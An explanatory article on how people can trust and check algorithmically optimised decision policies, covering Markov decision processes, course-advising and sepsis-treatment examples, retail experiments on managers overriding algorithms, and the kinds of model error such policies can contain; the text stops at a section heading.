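# Trusting and checking automatically optimised decision policies: what explanation can do

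## What is an optimised decision policy, and why is its advice hard to judge?

A decision policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation a system can meet. For example, a small shop might use the simple policy "order forty more when fewer than ten are left". An optimised policy is one that an algorithm finds by searching for the rule that scores highest on an objective. People state the objective and supply a model of the problem or records of past decisions. Researchers have built such policies to advise students on their courses and to recommend drug treatment in hospitals, and large retailers use them to restock warehouses. The method suits problems in which each choice affects later choices, because a computer can work through far more possible futures than a person can.

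The people who act on the advice see very little of that work. A student gets two course codes, and a doctor gets a yes or a no to a drug. Deciding whether to follow the advice and noticing if it is wrong are separate problems, and both are hard because of how the algorithm arrives at its answer.

### The Markov decision process

Most of this work uses one mathematical form, the Markov decision process (MDP), which dates from operations research in the 1950s. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the decision-maker can do in it. The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. The reward function assigns a numerical value to each outcome. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Anything from the past that still matters, such as a grade in an earlier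 course, therefore has to be part of the state.

Two more numbers determine how much future rewards count in the calculation. The horizon is the number of decisions included. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward eight steps away counts for about 92 per cent of its full value, and with γ = 1, delay does not reduce it.

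In symbols, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. A policy π assigns an action π(s) to each state. Its value from a starting state s is the expected total of discounted rewards up to the horizon:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and every aₜ = π(sₜ)

The action value, or Q-value, is the expected total from taking one particular action now and following the policy afterwards:

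Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), summing over all next states s′

An optimal policy has the highest value in every state, and its values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V⋆(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward from the best available action plus the values of the states it may lead to, each weighted by its probability. Because V⋆ appears on both sides of the equation, a standard way of solving it is value iteration, which starts with a guess for the value of every state, applies the equation to all of them, and repeats until the values settle. With a short horizon, one can instead work backwards from the last decision. The recommended action in any state is the one with the highest action value.

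### Three settings

A group at the University of Waterloo in Canada uses course advising as its running example. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, modelled students with three terms left who take two electives in each. The state consists of the student's grades, number of courses passed, subject areas covered and terms remaining, which makes 117.4 million possible states. An action is a choice of two electives from seven, so there are 21 actions. The reward is for passing six electives and for covering three areas. Khan (2013), in *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning*, explains that the reward comes only at the end of the third term, so that a student who meets a requirement early does not collect it twice.

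Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied hospital treatment in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, using records of 36,570 stays in Michigan. Loop diuretics draw excess fluid out of the body, and doctors differ over when to start and stop them. The state is the patient's health on a given day, which the team reduced from 243 numbers to one of 60 types. The action is to give the drug that day or not. The reward is zero until the stay ends or reaches eight days; then it is +100 for a patient discharged alive and −100 for one who died, with γ = 0.99.

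*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these systems, which orders stock for Tmall, the shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. By October 2025 the policy was restocking every product on the site, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The state combines the product's category, delivery time and any coming promotion with the stock on hand and on its way. The action is a quantity to order. The reward is the negative of a penalty that combines the share of days that end with the product sold out and the average time a unit sits in the warehouse.

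A problem with sixty states and two actions is small, but stock control problems are usually enormous. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) points out that they fit the MDP form naturally, though they often have too many states to solve exactly. Alibaba instead uses reinforcement learning, which here means adjusting a neural network over many simulated runs of past demand until its orders score well.

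### A two-term example

Suppose a student has two terms left and chooses one course in each. This term the choice is between Survey, which 90 per cent of similar students pass, and Foundations, which 70 per cent pass. A pass in either is worth 10 points. Next term anyone can take Seminar, which also has a 90 per cent pass rate and is worth 10 points for a pass. Students who have passed Foundations can instead take Advanced, which has an 80 per cent pass rate and is worth 40 points for a pass because it completes a degree requirement. Points count the same in both terms.

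On this term alone, Survey wins: 0.9 × 10 = 9 points against 0.7 × 10 = 7. The action values come from starting at the last term and working back. A student who has passed Foundations can expect 0.8 × 40 = 32 points from Advanced or 9 from Seminar, so that state is worth 32. Everyone else has only Seminar, worth 9. Then:

Q(now, Survey) = 9 + 9 = 18

Q(now, Foundations) = 7 + (0.7 × 32) + (0.3 × 9) = 32.1

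The policy recommends Foundations by a wide margin, though the student is more likely to fail it and can expect 2 fewer points from it this term. Taking it gains the student 16.1 points later. A student who asked why would need to hear about Advanced, a course the recommendation does not mention.

The student would also need to know which numbers the advice depends on, which the one word "Foundations" doesn't show. Someone with no interest in Advanced, who values a pass in it at less than about 15 points, should take Survey. The pass rate for Foundations matters much less, since it would have to drop from 70 per cent to about 27 before the recommendation changed.

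### Where the difficulty comes from

In a talk at the University of Kentucky, *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, Poupart, Khan and Black (2010) list three things that make a good policy hard to work out: actions have uncertain effects, there are several objectives, and decisions follow one another. Khan gives much the same reasons why the finished policy is hard to explain, and emphasises effects that come long after the action.

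Because effects are uncertain, a single result is poor evidence about the advice. Three in ten students who rightly take Foundations will fail it. Bad advice followed by a good outcome is more worrying. In the Michigan records, the patient survived about 95 of every 100 stays, so a doctor who followed bad advice would nearly always see the patient survive.

When a policy has several objectives, somebody has to decide how much each counts against the others. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Alibaba's weights make a one-point cut in the stockout rate worth about as much as two days' less time in the warehouse. In *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, a policy chooses fluids and blood-pressure drugs during surgery. Its reward is +15 if the patient has no kidney injury within three days and −15 otherwise, with a further −1.75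 for each state of low blood pressure. Discounting aside, avoiding one kidney injury is therefore worth as much as avoiding roughly seventeen such states. An anaesthetist might well disagree with that weighting, but couldn't see it from a recommended dose.

When results are delayed, even a policy's designers find it hard to tell which action produced them. Time in the warehouse is averaged over a whole period and cannot be divided exactly among individual orders, so Alibaba assigns each order the figure for the interval between its arrival and the next order's. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* scored steroid doses by whether the patient survived. It also tried adding small intermediate rewards for better organ function and lower blood sugar, capped so that they could not outweigh survival.

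### Why showing the working does not help

Some older advisory programs could answer "why?" by printing their reasoning. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, used if–then rules collected from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a consultation in which a doctor, asked whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply: given the laboratory findings about the organism, an infection caught outside the hospital would be strong evidence (0.8) for one family of bacteria. Typing HOW displays the rules behind an earlier finding.

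Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* showed that these traces could not justify MYCIN's rules themselves. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight without recording the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. A doctor could still read the rule and dispute it.

An optimised policy has no rules of that kind to print. The best action, as Khan, Poupart and Black, in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, observe, comes from maximising over the entire transition model and reward function. A trace would be arithmetic, and a great deal of it: written out state by state, one pass of the Bellman equation through the course-advising model takes almost 2.5 billion action values. Reading them would settle little anyway. Nobody doubts the equation. What needs checking is what went into it, the pass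 rates and the points. (Where the algorithm only approximates the best policy, Khan adds, the computation comes under suspicion too, so there can be solution errors as well as model errors.)

The short answer to "why this action?" is that it has the highest expected utility, meaning the highest action value. Poupart and colleagues call this the most primitive explanation. It holds for every action an optimal policy recommends, even if the underlying model is absurd, so it cannot help anyone tell a sound model from an absurd one. Including the figures adds little. If the designers had made every reward ten times larger, the student's 32.1 against 18 would become 321 against 180, and the advice would be the same. Unless the rewards stand for something tangible like money or time, the numbers express only a preference. Each number is also a single total, so nobody can see from 32.1 that 22.4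 of it depends on passing Foundations and going on to Advanced. Explanation templates, sentences that a program fills in with expected outcomes, are one attempt to break down that total.

### Two problems and two audiences

Poupart and colleagues ask how anyone who automates decisions in this way can ensure that users trust the policy, and how they can verify that the model and the policy are correct. The two questions are easy to confuse because an explanation looks like an answer to both.

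Users are the people who act on a recommendation, such as the student, the doctor or the stock buyer. They know their own circumstances but usually nothing about the model. The other audience is the experts who build or vet the system. Khan describes designers who repeatedly adjust parameters until the output looks right but still cannot confirm that the policy reflects what they wanted. *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs*, by Khan, Poupart and Black, describes a course adviser whose transition model the researchers first wrote by hand and later estimated from the records of 14,000 students. Vetting also requires knowledge of both the mathematics and the subject, which one person rarely has. Someone who understands the Bellman equation may know nothing about diuretics. Sometimes a user is also a checker. The Waterloo group built explanations for a system that prompts people with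 dementia through washing their hands, and meant them for the caregiver, who has to judge whether the prompts make sense.

The two problems have different tests of success. An explanation wins trust if it leads more people to follow the advice, and it serves verification if it helps people recognise bad advice. Suppose the student hears that Foundations is the only way into Advanced, which completes a degree requirement. That explanation would be just as true and persuasive if someone had entered the pass rate in Advanced as 80 per cent when it was really 8, and Survey was therefore the better choice. Including the 80 per cent figure in the explanation would at least give a student who had heard about Advanced a reason to object.

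The goal, then, should be calibrated trust rather than more trust. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of how people use automatic systems, Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, and distrust leads to disuse, which is rejecting automation that would help. For a policy that gives its advice one decision at a time, calibrated trust means relying on the advice when it is good and not when it is bad.

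Lee and See want trust to have resolution and specificity, as well as being right on average. Resolution means that a large difference in capability makes a large difference to trust. Specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the whole system. Of the diuretic policy's 60 patient types, for example, it left the choice to clinicians in 36, recommended what most of them already did in 22, and departed significantly from their practice in 2. A doctor could gain considerable general confidence from the 22, but that confidence would be of little use in the 2 where following the policy means going against colleagues.

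Lee and See name three kinds of information on which trust can rest: the system's performance, the process by which it works and the purpose its designers had for it. When rewards are uncertain and late, it takes a long time to learn how well a policy performs, and a student who goes through the last three terms of a degree once will never see a track record. The student therefore has to rely much more on process, through some account of how the policy reached its advice that they can compare with what they already know.

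## What is lost when people override good advice or follow bad advice?

To measure what is lost when people override advice, someone has to ignore a random share of the overrides and compare the results. A hospital could hardly do that, but several retailers have. Some of their systems choose prices or stock by kinds of optimisation other than MDPs, but the people who use them are in much the same position as the student and the doctor.

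### Vetoing a decision and correcting a forecast

*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) describes a tool that a US car-parts retailer built to flag underperforming products for removal from particular stores. The tool forecast demand for each item in each store from local car registrations, weather and sales history. The company's buyers, or merchants, rejected more than half of its choices and kept the products. Management wanted to know whether the merchants did this out of pride or because they had information that the tool lacked.

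*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a twelve-month test at a retailer whose merchants could override its decision tool. The retailer carried out the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, across more than 30,000 products. The stores that carried out the overrides were 5.77 per cent less profitable. The overrides reduced profitability on mature and declining products, which made up most of the range, but raised it by more than 23 per cent on products new to the market.

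A new part has little sales history to forecast from. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealership, which buys them directly from the manufacturer. Suppliers therefore learn about early demand that does not appear in the retailer's data. Interviews suggested that merchants and suppliers exchange this kind of information all the time. Such exchanges are a plausible explanation of the 23 per cent, though the experiment did not vary what the merchants knew.

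In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare-parts chain change a demand forecast before an inventory algorithm used it to add products to some stores and remove them from others. The merchants could do this for one group of products, while the algorithm ran without them for the other group. The merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92 per cent on average.

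About two-thirds of that gain came from the tenth of products with the highest gross margins, and 97 per cent came from the top fifth, according to the web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, which covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Between the tenth and fortieth percentiles of margin, the merchants' changes slightly reduced profit. Yet among established products, the merchants changed the forecasts for almost as large a share of the low-margin ones (79 per cent) as of the high-margin ones (82 per cent). As in the earlier experiment, their changes helped far more with new products, although only 521 products were new.

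The appendix also works out how a well-informed merchant can make a forecast worse. Let ε be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus true demand) and η the merchant's change to the forecast. After the change, the variance of the error is:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The merchants' changes vary from product to product, and that variation, var(η), adds noise to the forecasts. If the merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low, the covariance between their changes and the algorithm's errors is negative, which reduces the noise. The forecasts improve only if this covariance is below −½ var(η). In the experiment, var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the variance of the forecast errors fell by about 1,768. Had the covariance been −1,000, the merchants would still have known something about the algorithm's errors,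 but their changes would have made the forecasts worse.

Together, the experiments suggest that people do better to correct the algorithm's inputs than to override its output. A merchant who hears from a supplier that a part will sell well has learned something about demand, but whether a given store should stock the part also depends on the part's margin and on what else could take the space, which the algorithm is better placed to weigh. In MDP terms, changing the demand forecast corrects the transition model, and the algorithm then recomputes the action. Vetoing the removal of a part replaces the action but leaves the wrong forecast in the model, where it can produce the same bad advice next time.

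How best to combine people's judgement with an algorithm's is less clear. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, which used a laboratory experiment and a field study, found that forecasts were more accurate when the algorithm learned how much weight to give people's judgements than when people adjusted its output or their judgement was fed in as one more input. But this comparison was of accuracy, and Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele found that a more accurate forecast need not mean more profit.

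The 5.77 and 4.92 per cent figures also can't be compared directly, because merchants were not randomly assigned to veto decisions or adjust forecasts. The tool in the 2020 study only proposed removing products, so merchants who overrode it could err only by keeping too much, whereas the later algorithm also added them. The 2020 experiment compared stores, while the 2025 experiment compared products. Each percentage is also relative to how well that study's algorithm did alone. If the later algorithm started from poorer forecasts, merchants had more to correct, and they might have raised profits by vetoing its decisions too.

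### Clearance prices at Zara

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, left its managers free to reject a pricing system's advice because it expected them to see that the advice was good. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied the chain's end-of-season sales, in which one manager per country decides every week how far to mark down each price category. Managers used to divide the remaining stock by the current rate of sale, and if the stock would outlast the sale period, they cut the price. The new system forecasts demand and uses dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, to find the prices that bring in the most revenue. Sometimes the best plan is to hold a price and leave some stock unsold.

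In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. Managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara assumed they would follow the recommendations. In the winter 2010 sale, however, managers accepted only 61.0 per cent of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46.4 per cent in franchise countries. Most deviations were price cuts. The median recommended markdown was zero, while the median markdown managers chose was 19.9 per cent. Managers were also more likely to deviate the longer the stock would take to sell out, as would be expected if they were still using the old rule.

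In summer 2011 Zara added to the managers' screen the measure that the system was maximising, which was clearance revenue as a share of what the starting stock would have fetched at full price. This had no measurable effect on adherence. A year later Zara added a benchmark, the manager's own figure for the same week and product group in the previous year. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries with Zara's own shops.

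That comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because Zara made each change everywhere at once. The franchise managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations improved by 15.3 points, while those who had accepted the most fell by 4.7. Regression to the mean alone would produce some of that pattern. Revenue improved over the same period, and IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who deviated more often earned less.

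The benchmark showed managers how well they were doing by the system's own standard, but not why the system recommended a particular price. If the forecast behind a price had been badly wrong, the new screen would not have helped anyone notice, and more managers would probably have accepted the price.

### Blocked discounts and bigger boxes

At Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, an algorithm chooses a discount each week for each product in each country. Category managers override it for about 7 per cent of daily prices. They can only lower a price, and they have to choose the same discount for every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested what happened when the company blocked these overrides.

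The team ranked the overrides in advance by comparing the forecast profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's. To limit commercial risk, the team included only the lower-ranked half in the first trial, which ran for 15 days on about 33,000 products in 12 countries without the category managers' knowledge. The second trial ran for 13 days on about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override. The table gives the effect on the products whose prices managers had tried to change.

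| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trial: lower-ranked half only | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second trial: all | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second trial: results for lower-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second trial: results for higher-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237 per cent figure is so large partly because profits started low. With the overrides in place, half of the products in that trial, taken together, were losing money. Blocking every override brought no gain, because it also removed the ones that worked. Where the manager's price looked best in advance, blocking it reduced profit by about a third.

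Huelden and colleagues conclude that a company can screen overrides and let the better ones through. One weakness is that the screen relies on the algorithm's own forecasts. If a category manager realises that a style has gone out of fashion before the sales data show it, the forecast will still be too high, and the screen might well block a price cut that the product needs. Huelden and colleagues suspect that many of the profitable overrides came instead from managers going beyond the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, when there was good reason. Both trials were also short, and after two weeks a price cut that clears stock before the end of the season could still look like a loss.

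People sometimes deviate from instructions because they are hard to carry out. In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm prescribes which items go into which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, which slowed the work. Some packers had seen a better solution, while others could not or would not pack the box exactly as prescribed.

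The researchers changed the algorithm instead of trying to persuade the packers. The new version predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for them beforehand. In a randomised trial, the rate of switching to larger boxes fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent for these packages, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. The original algorithm was designed to fill boxes efficiently and generally did not account for what packers would do with its instructions. This was a model error, meaning that the instructions were good according to an inaccurate model of the world. The packers' deviations helped the researchers correct it.

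### Following bad advice

The loss from following bad advice is harder to measure. A company can log every override, but it has no record of the overrides that people should have made and didn't. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the advice and know what is wrong with it.

One standard task is the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy copies in the morning before knowing the day's demand. Suppose a copy costs 4 and sells for 10, unsold copies are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller should keep buying while the chance of selling one more copy is above 40 per cent, which means buying 60 copies for an expected profit of 180. A risk-averse adviser would recommend fewer, perhaps 40, which makes profits steadier but lowers the average to 160. A seller who cannot afford a bad day might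 want that, but a large retailer that places thousands of such orders would give up a ninth of its profit for very little benefit.

Narayanan, Somasundaram and Seifert (2025), in *Risk-averse algorithmic support and inventory management*, gave people a version of this task with several products, along with recommendations from algorithms set to particular levels of risk aversion. Highly risk-averse recommendations strongly affected what people ordered, and the effect persisted after the recommendations stopped. The effect was similar whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm, and whether participants had chosen the algorithm or the researchers had assigned it.

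The researchers had predicted this from anchoring, the tendency to start from an available number and adjust away from it. *Risk-averse algorithmic support in resource allocation problems*, a related dissertation from IE University in Spain, found that the most risk-averse advice influenced people most, even though they hedged away from it. Someone who disagrees with a recommendation and deliberately orders more can therefore still order less than they would have without it, though an override log would record them as resisting the advice.

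Narayanan and colleagues suggest that firms could use this effect to improve orders with cautious algorithms while leaving managers in charge. That makes sense where managers have been ordering too much. Where the caution is itself the mistake, people might go on ordering too little after the company had found the fault and switched the system off. Checking a policy against the habits of experienced staff would also be harder, because after a year of working with the policy, their agreement with it would be weak evidence that it was right. It is still uncertain how long the effect would last among professional buyers who see their own sales figures every week. Wrong advice has misled clinicians in experiments on explanation, so professional training does not guarantee protection against it.

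### Why an override is ambiguous evidence

When the student in the earlier example chooses Survey over Foundations, the system records the same override whether the student is giving too much weight to the 30 per cent chance of failing or has no interest in Advanced. In the second case, Survey is the right choice and the reward function is wrong for that student.

The retail studies include both biased and informed overrides. At Zara, the deviations followed an old habit, and the managers had a financial reason to want what the system maximised, so bias is a good explanation. The car-parts merchants' vetoes cost money on old products but made money on new ones, where the merchants probably had private information. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite several earlier cases in which users deviated because an algorithm left out relevant costs or incentives, and the developers improved the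 algorithm once they understood why.

Stakeholder pressure, incentives and even a system's name can also affect how people respond to advice, though they have little to do with bias or private information. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, found that managers improved forecasts by overriding selectively when there was little history or much uncertainty. Their overrides could do harm when stakeholders pressured them or their incentives conflicted with accuracy. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations. Managers consistently corrected forecast errors, but the label "AI" changed how they interpreted the system's performance.

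Adherence is therefore a poor measure of calibrated trust. Treating every override as resistance and training staff to stop overriding might prevent Zara's unnecessary markdowns, but it would also have lost the car-parts retailer its 23 per cent gain on new products.

Researchers can use results to tell good overrides from bad ones, but only if they have many overrides to study. Kesavan and Kushwaha needed a year and thousands of products to do this. The diuretic policy goes against doctors' usual practice for very few types of patient, so a hospital might wait a long time for enough overrides. The hospital also could not ignore half of them at random.

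But it could ask the doctor for a reason, just as a university could ask the student. If the student said "I don't want to take Advanced", an adviser would know exactly which number to change. However, the student can give that reason only if they know the recommendation depends on Advanced.

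## In what ways can an optimised policy be wrong?

The student with no interest in Advanced reveals a fault in the reward function. A policy can also be wrong in several other ways, and who is best placed to notice depends on the fault.

An optimised policy has a solution error if it is not the best policy for its own model. It has a model error if it is the best policy for its model, but the model misrepresents the world or what people want. Even when the two errors do equal harm, they may need different people to find them.

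### A stock example

Suppose a shop buys an item for 2 and sells it for 10, and unsold items are worthless. Daily demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. This is the newsvendor problem again, with cheaper stock, so the cut-off is now a 20 per cent chance of selling one more item, and the best order is 80. If the shop orders q items, it sells q − q²/200 on average, so its expected profit is:

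10(q − q²/200) − 2q = 8q − q²/20

An order of 80 earns 320, and no other order earns more.

Now suppose the ordering software saves time by comparing only orders of 0, 50 and 100. It picks 100, which earns 300. This is a solution error, because the model of demand is right and 80 is better under that model. Anyone with the model and a computer can find the error without visiting the shop. In an MDP, they would look for a state where another action has a higher action value than the recommended one. If there is no such state, the policy is optimal for its model.

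Suppose instead that the search is perfect but the shelf has only ever held 60 items. On 40 per cent of days customers want more than 60, but the till records 60 sales. Statisticians call such records censored, because a figure of 60 means only that demand was at least 60. If a model treats sales as demand, then demand in the model never exceeds 60 and a sixty-first item would never sell, so the best order under the model is 60.

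| Order | Profit the model predicts | True expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 300 | 300 |
| 80 | 260 | 320 |

The shop earns 20 a day less than it could, but its accounts will never show this. The model correctly predicts an average profit of 300 from ordering 60. It is wrong only about larger orders, which the shop does not place. Refitting the model every month would not help, because the new sales figures would also be capped at 60.

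A shop manager told only to "order 60" has little reason to object, since the shop has always stocked 60. But if the manager is also told that the reason is that demand never exceeds 60, they will know this is false, because they have seen customers leave when the shelf was empty. An analyst might wonder why sales so often come to exactly 60, but couldn't tell from the sales figures alone whether customers wanted more. To find out, the shop would have to count the customers it turns away or stock more for a while.

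Khan treats an expert's rejection of an explanation as a sign that the model is deficient. That is right for this manager, but experts can also reject a sound explanation out of habit.

### Four kinds of model error

The censored records gave the shop's model wrong transition probabilities. Entering the pass rate in Advanced as 80 per cent when it was 8 per cent would be the same kind of fault. People who have watched the outcomes, such as the shop manager or a lecturer who teaches the course, are the most likely to notice these faults. They need to see the probability itself, in terms they use at work.

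Wrong rewards are harder to catch from data, because records show what happened, not what anyone should have preferred. The people whose preferences the rewards are meant to express have to judge them. To do so, they need to see what the policy counts and how much of one thing it would give up for another, such as how much low blood pressure it would accept to avoid one kidney injury.

When a state variable is missing, the model treats two different situations as one. Students who tried the Waterloo course adviser, for example, complained that it left out their interests. The person on the spot often knows the missing fact, as the car-parts merchants knew what their suppliers had told them. Such a person needs a list of everything the model takes into account, but even with the list, a missing variable is harder to notice than a wrong number.

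The last kind of error comes from situations that the data hardly cover. Suppose 80 per cent of a certain type of patient survive whatever the treatment, and doctors have tried one unusual treatment on only two of them. There is a 64 per cent chance that both survived, which would make the treatment look perfect. An optimiser compares many treatments and picks the one with the highest estimate, so it is especially likely to pick a fluke like this. An analyst can find the problem by counting the cases behind each estimate. A doctor could too if the advice came with the count, because two survivors out of two are weak evidence for a treatment.

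These kinds of error overlap. For example, the shop's probabilities were wrong because it had no data on fuller shelves. A model can also leave out an action. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy whose only decision was when to intubate a patient. It recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did, because it had no other way to help patients who needed more care. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added other treatments.

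### The AI Clinician

All four kinds of model error came up in a dispute over a system for treating sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can lower blood pressure dangerously. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors traditionally aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving intravenous fluids first and then adding vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) if fluids are not enough. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

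In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy for choosing both doses. They built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They cut each patient's record into four-hour steps and sorted the steps into 750 states by 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. Each action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 choices. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting what happened next in 80 per cent of the records, leaving out any transition that occurred fewer than five times. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with γ = 0.99.

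Trying the policy on patients would have been dangerous, so the team estimated from old records how well it would have done. The estimate gave the most weight to patients whose doctors had acted as the policy would have. The team built 500 versions, kept the one whose estimate had the highest lower confidence bound, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to +100, the policy scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors had given, and it would have had patients on vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent under the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients who had received roughly the doses the policy recommended.

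Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticised nearly every part of this. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They emphasised that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device.

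### Were the scores believable?

Jeter and colleagues' most striking objection was that, in one of the team's own charts, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the no-drug score came only from patients who had received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave.

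The reply shows that the policy did more than leave patients alone, but its score could still have come from an unusual group of patients. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three members of the AI Clinician's team, had measured how unusual such a group can be by training a similar 750-state policy on records from the same hospital and testing it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step, and they had stayed for 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. The AI Clinician's team reduced this problem by assuming that the policy would choose some other action 1 per cent of the time. This gave every patient some weight, but very little to those whose doctors disagreed with the policy.

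The low mortality among patients who received matching doses is weak evidence as well. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. For both, mortality was lowest where the doctor's dose matched the policy's. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will look good on such a graph even if it is bad.

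Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that the transition probabilities fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment in which the model's patients received what real doctors would have given them. Mortality matched closely, at 22.47 per cent in the simulation and 22.5 per cent in reality. The shop's model would pass the same test, because it predicts the profit from the usual order perfectly, but it is wrong about the order that the shop should try.

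### Four-hour steps

A patient's blood pressure can fall, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover, all within four hours. The record for that four-hour step may then show a normal average pressure together with a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues warned that a policy could learn from such records to give the drug to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise between detail and the available data.

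Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system and plotted one patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is poor evidence about the original AI Clinician, because the rebuilt version used one-hour steps and a much smaller group of 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. But plotting a patient's blood pressure beside the advice is a good way to look for faults, since any intensive-care doctor can read the plot.

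Most researchers kept the four-hour step for years. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. It also paired each patient's condition with the treatment in the following step, so that a drug was no longer recorded with the recovery it had just caused.

Policies with one- and two-hour steps did best overall, at least when the training used a fixed estimate of how doctors behave. The differences were often small. On four-hour data, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9 out of 100, and the doctors scored 94.1. On hourly data, the eight-hour policy fell to 93.3. The four-hour step was therefore a weakness, but probably not the most serious one. These scores call for some caution because they also come from reweighting old records.

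### Survival as the only reward

Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician could not learn the connection between blood pressure and the drugs that raise it, because it was not rewarded for keeping blood pressure up. Komorowski and colleagues replied that intensive care treatments that improved short-term targets, such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels, have sometimes led to worse survival, which is what matters to patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) similarly warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that a policy with blood pressure as its only reward might overdose patients on vasopressors.

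Survival seems the better goal, but it is a single result that comes after as many as twenty decisions. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of reward. Every hour, its policy decides whether to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in patients already receiving a first, norepinephrine. The reward combines death in hospital with blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, which tends to rise in the blood during shock.

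A doctor could also disagree with the weights on these five components. The team repeated the analysis with equal weights, which can show whether the results depend on the weights, but doctors and patients still have to judge whether the weights are right.

### Missing information

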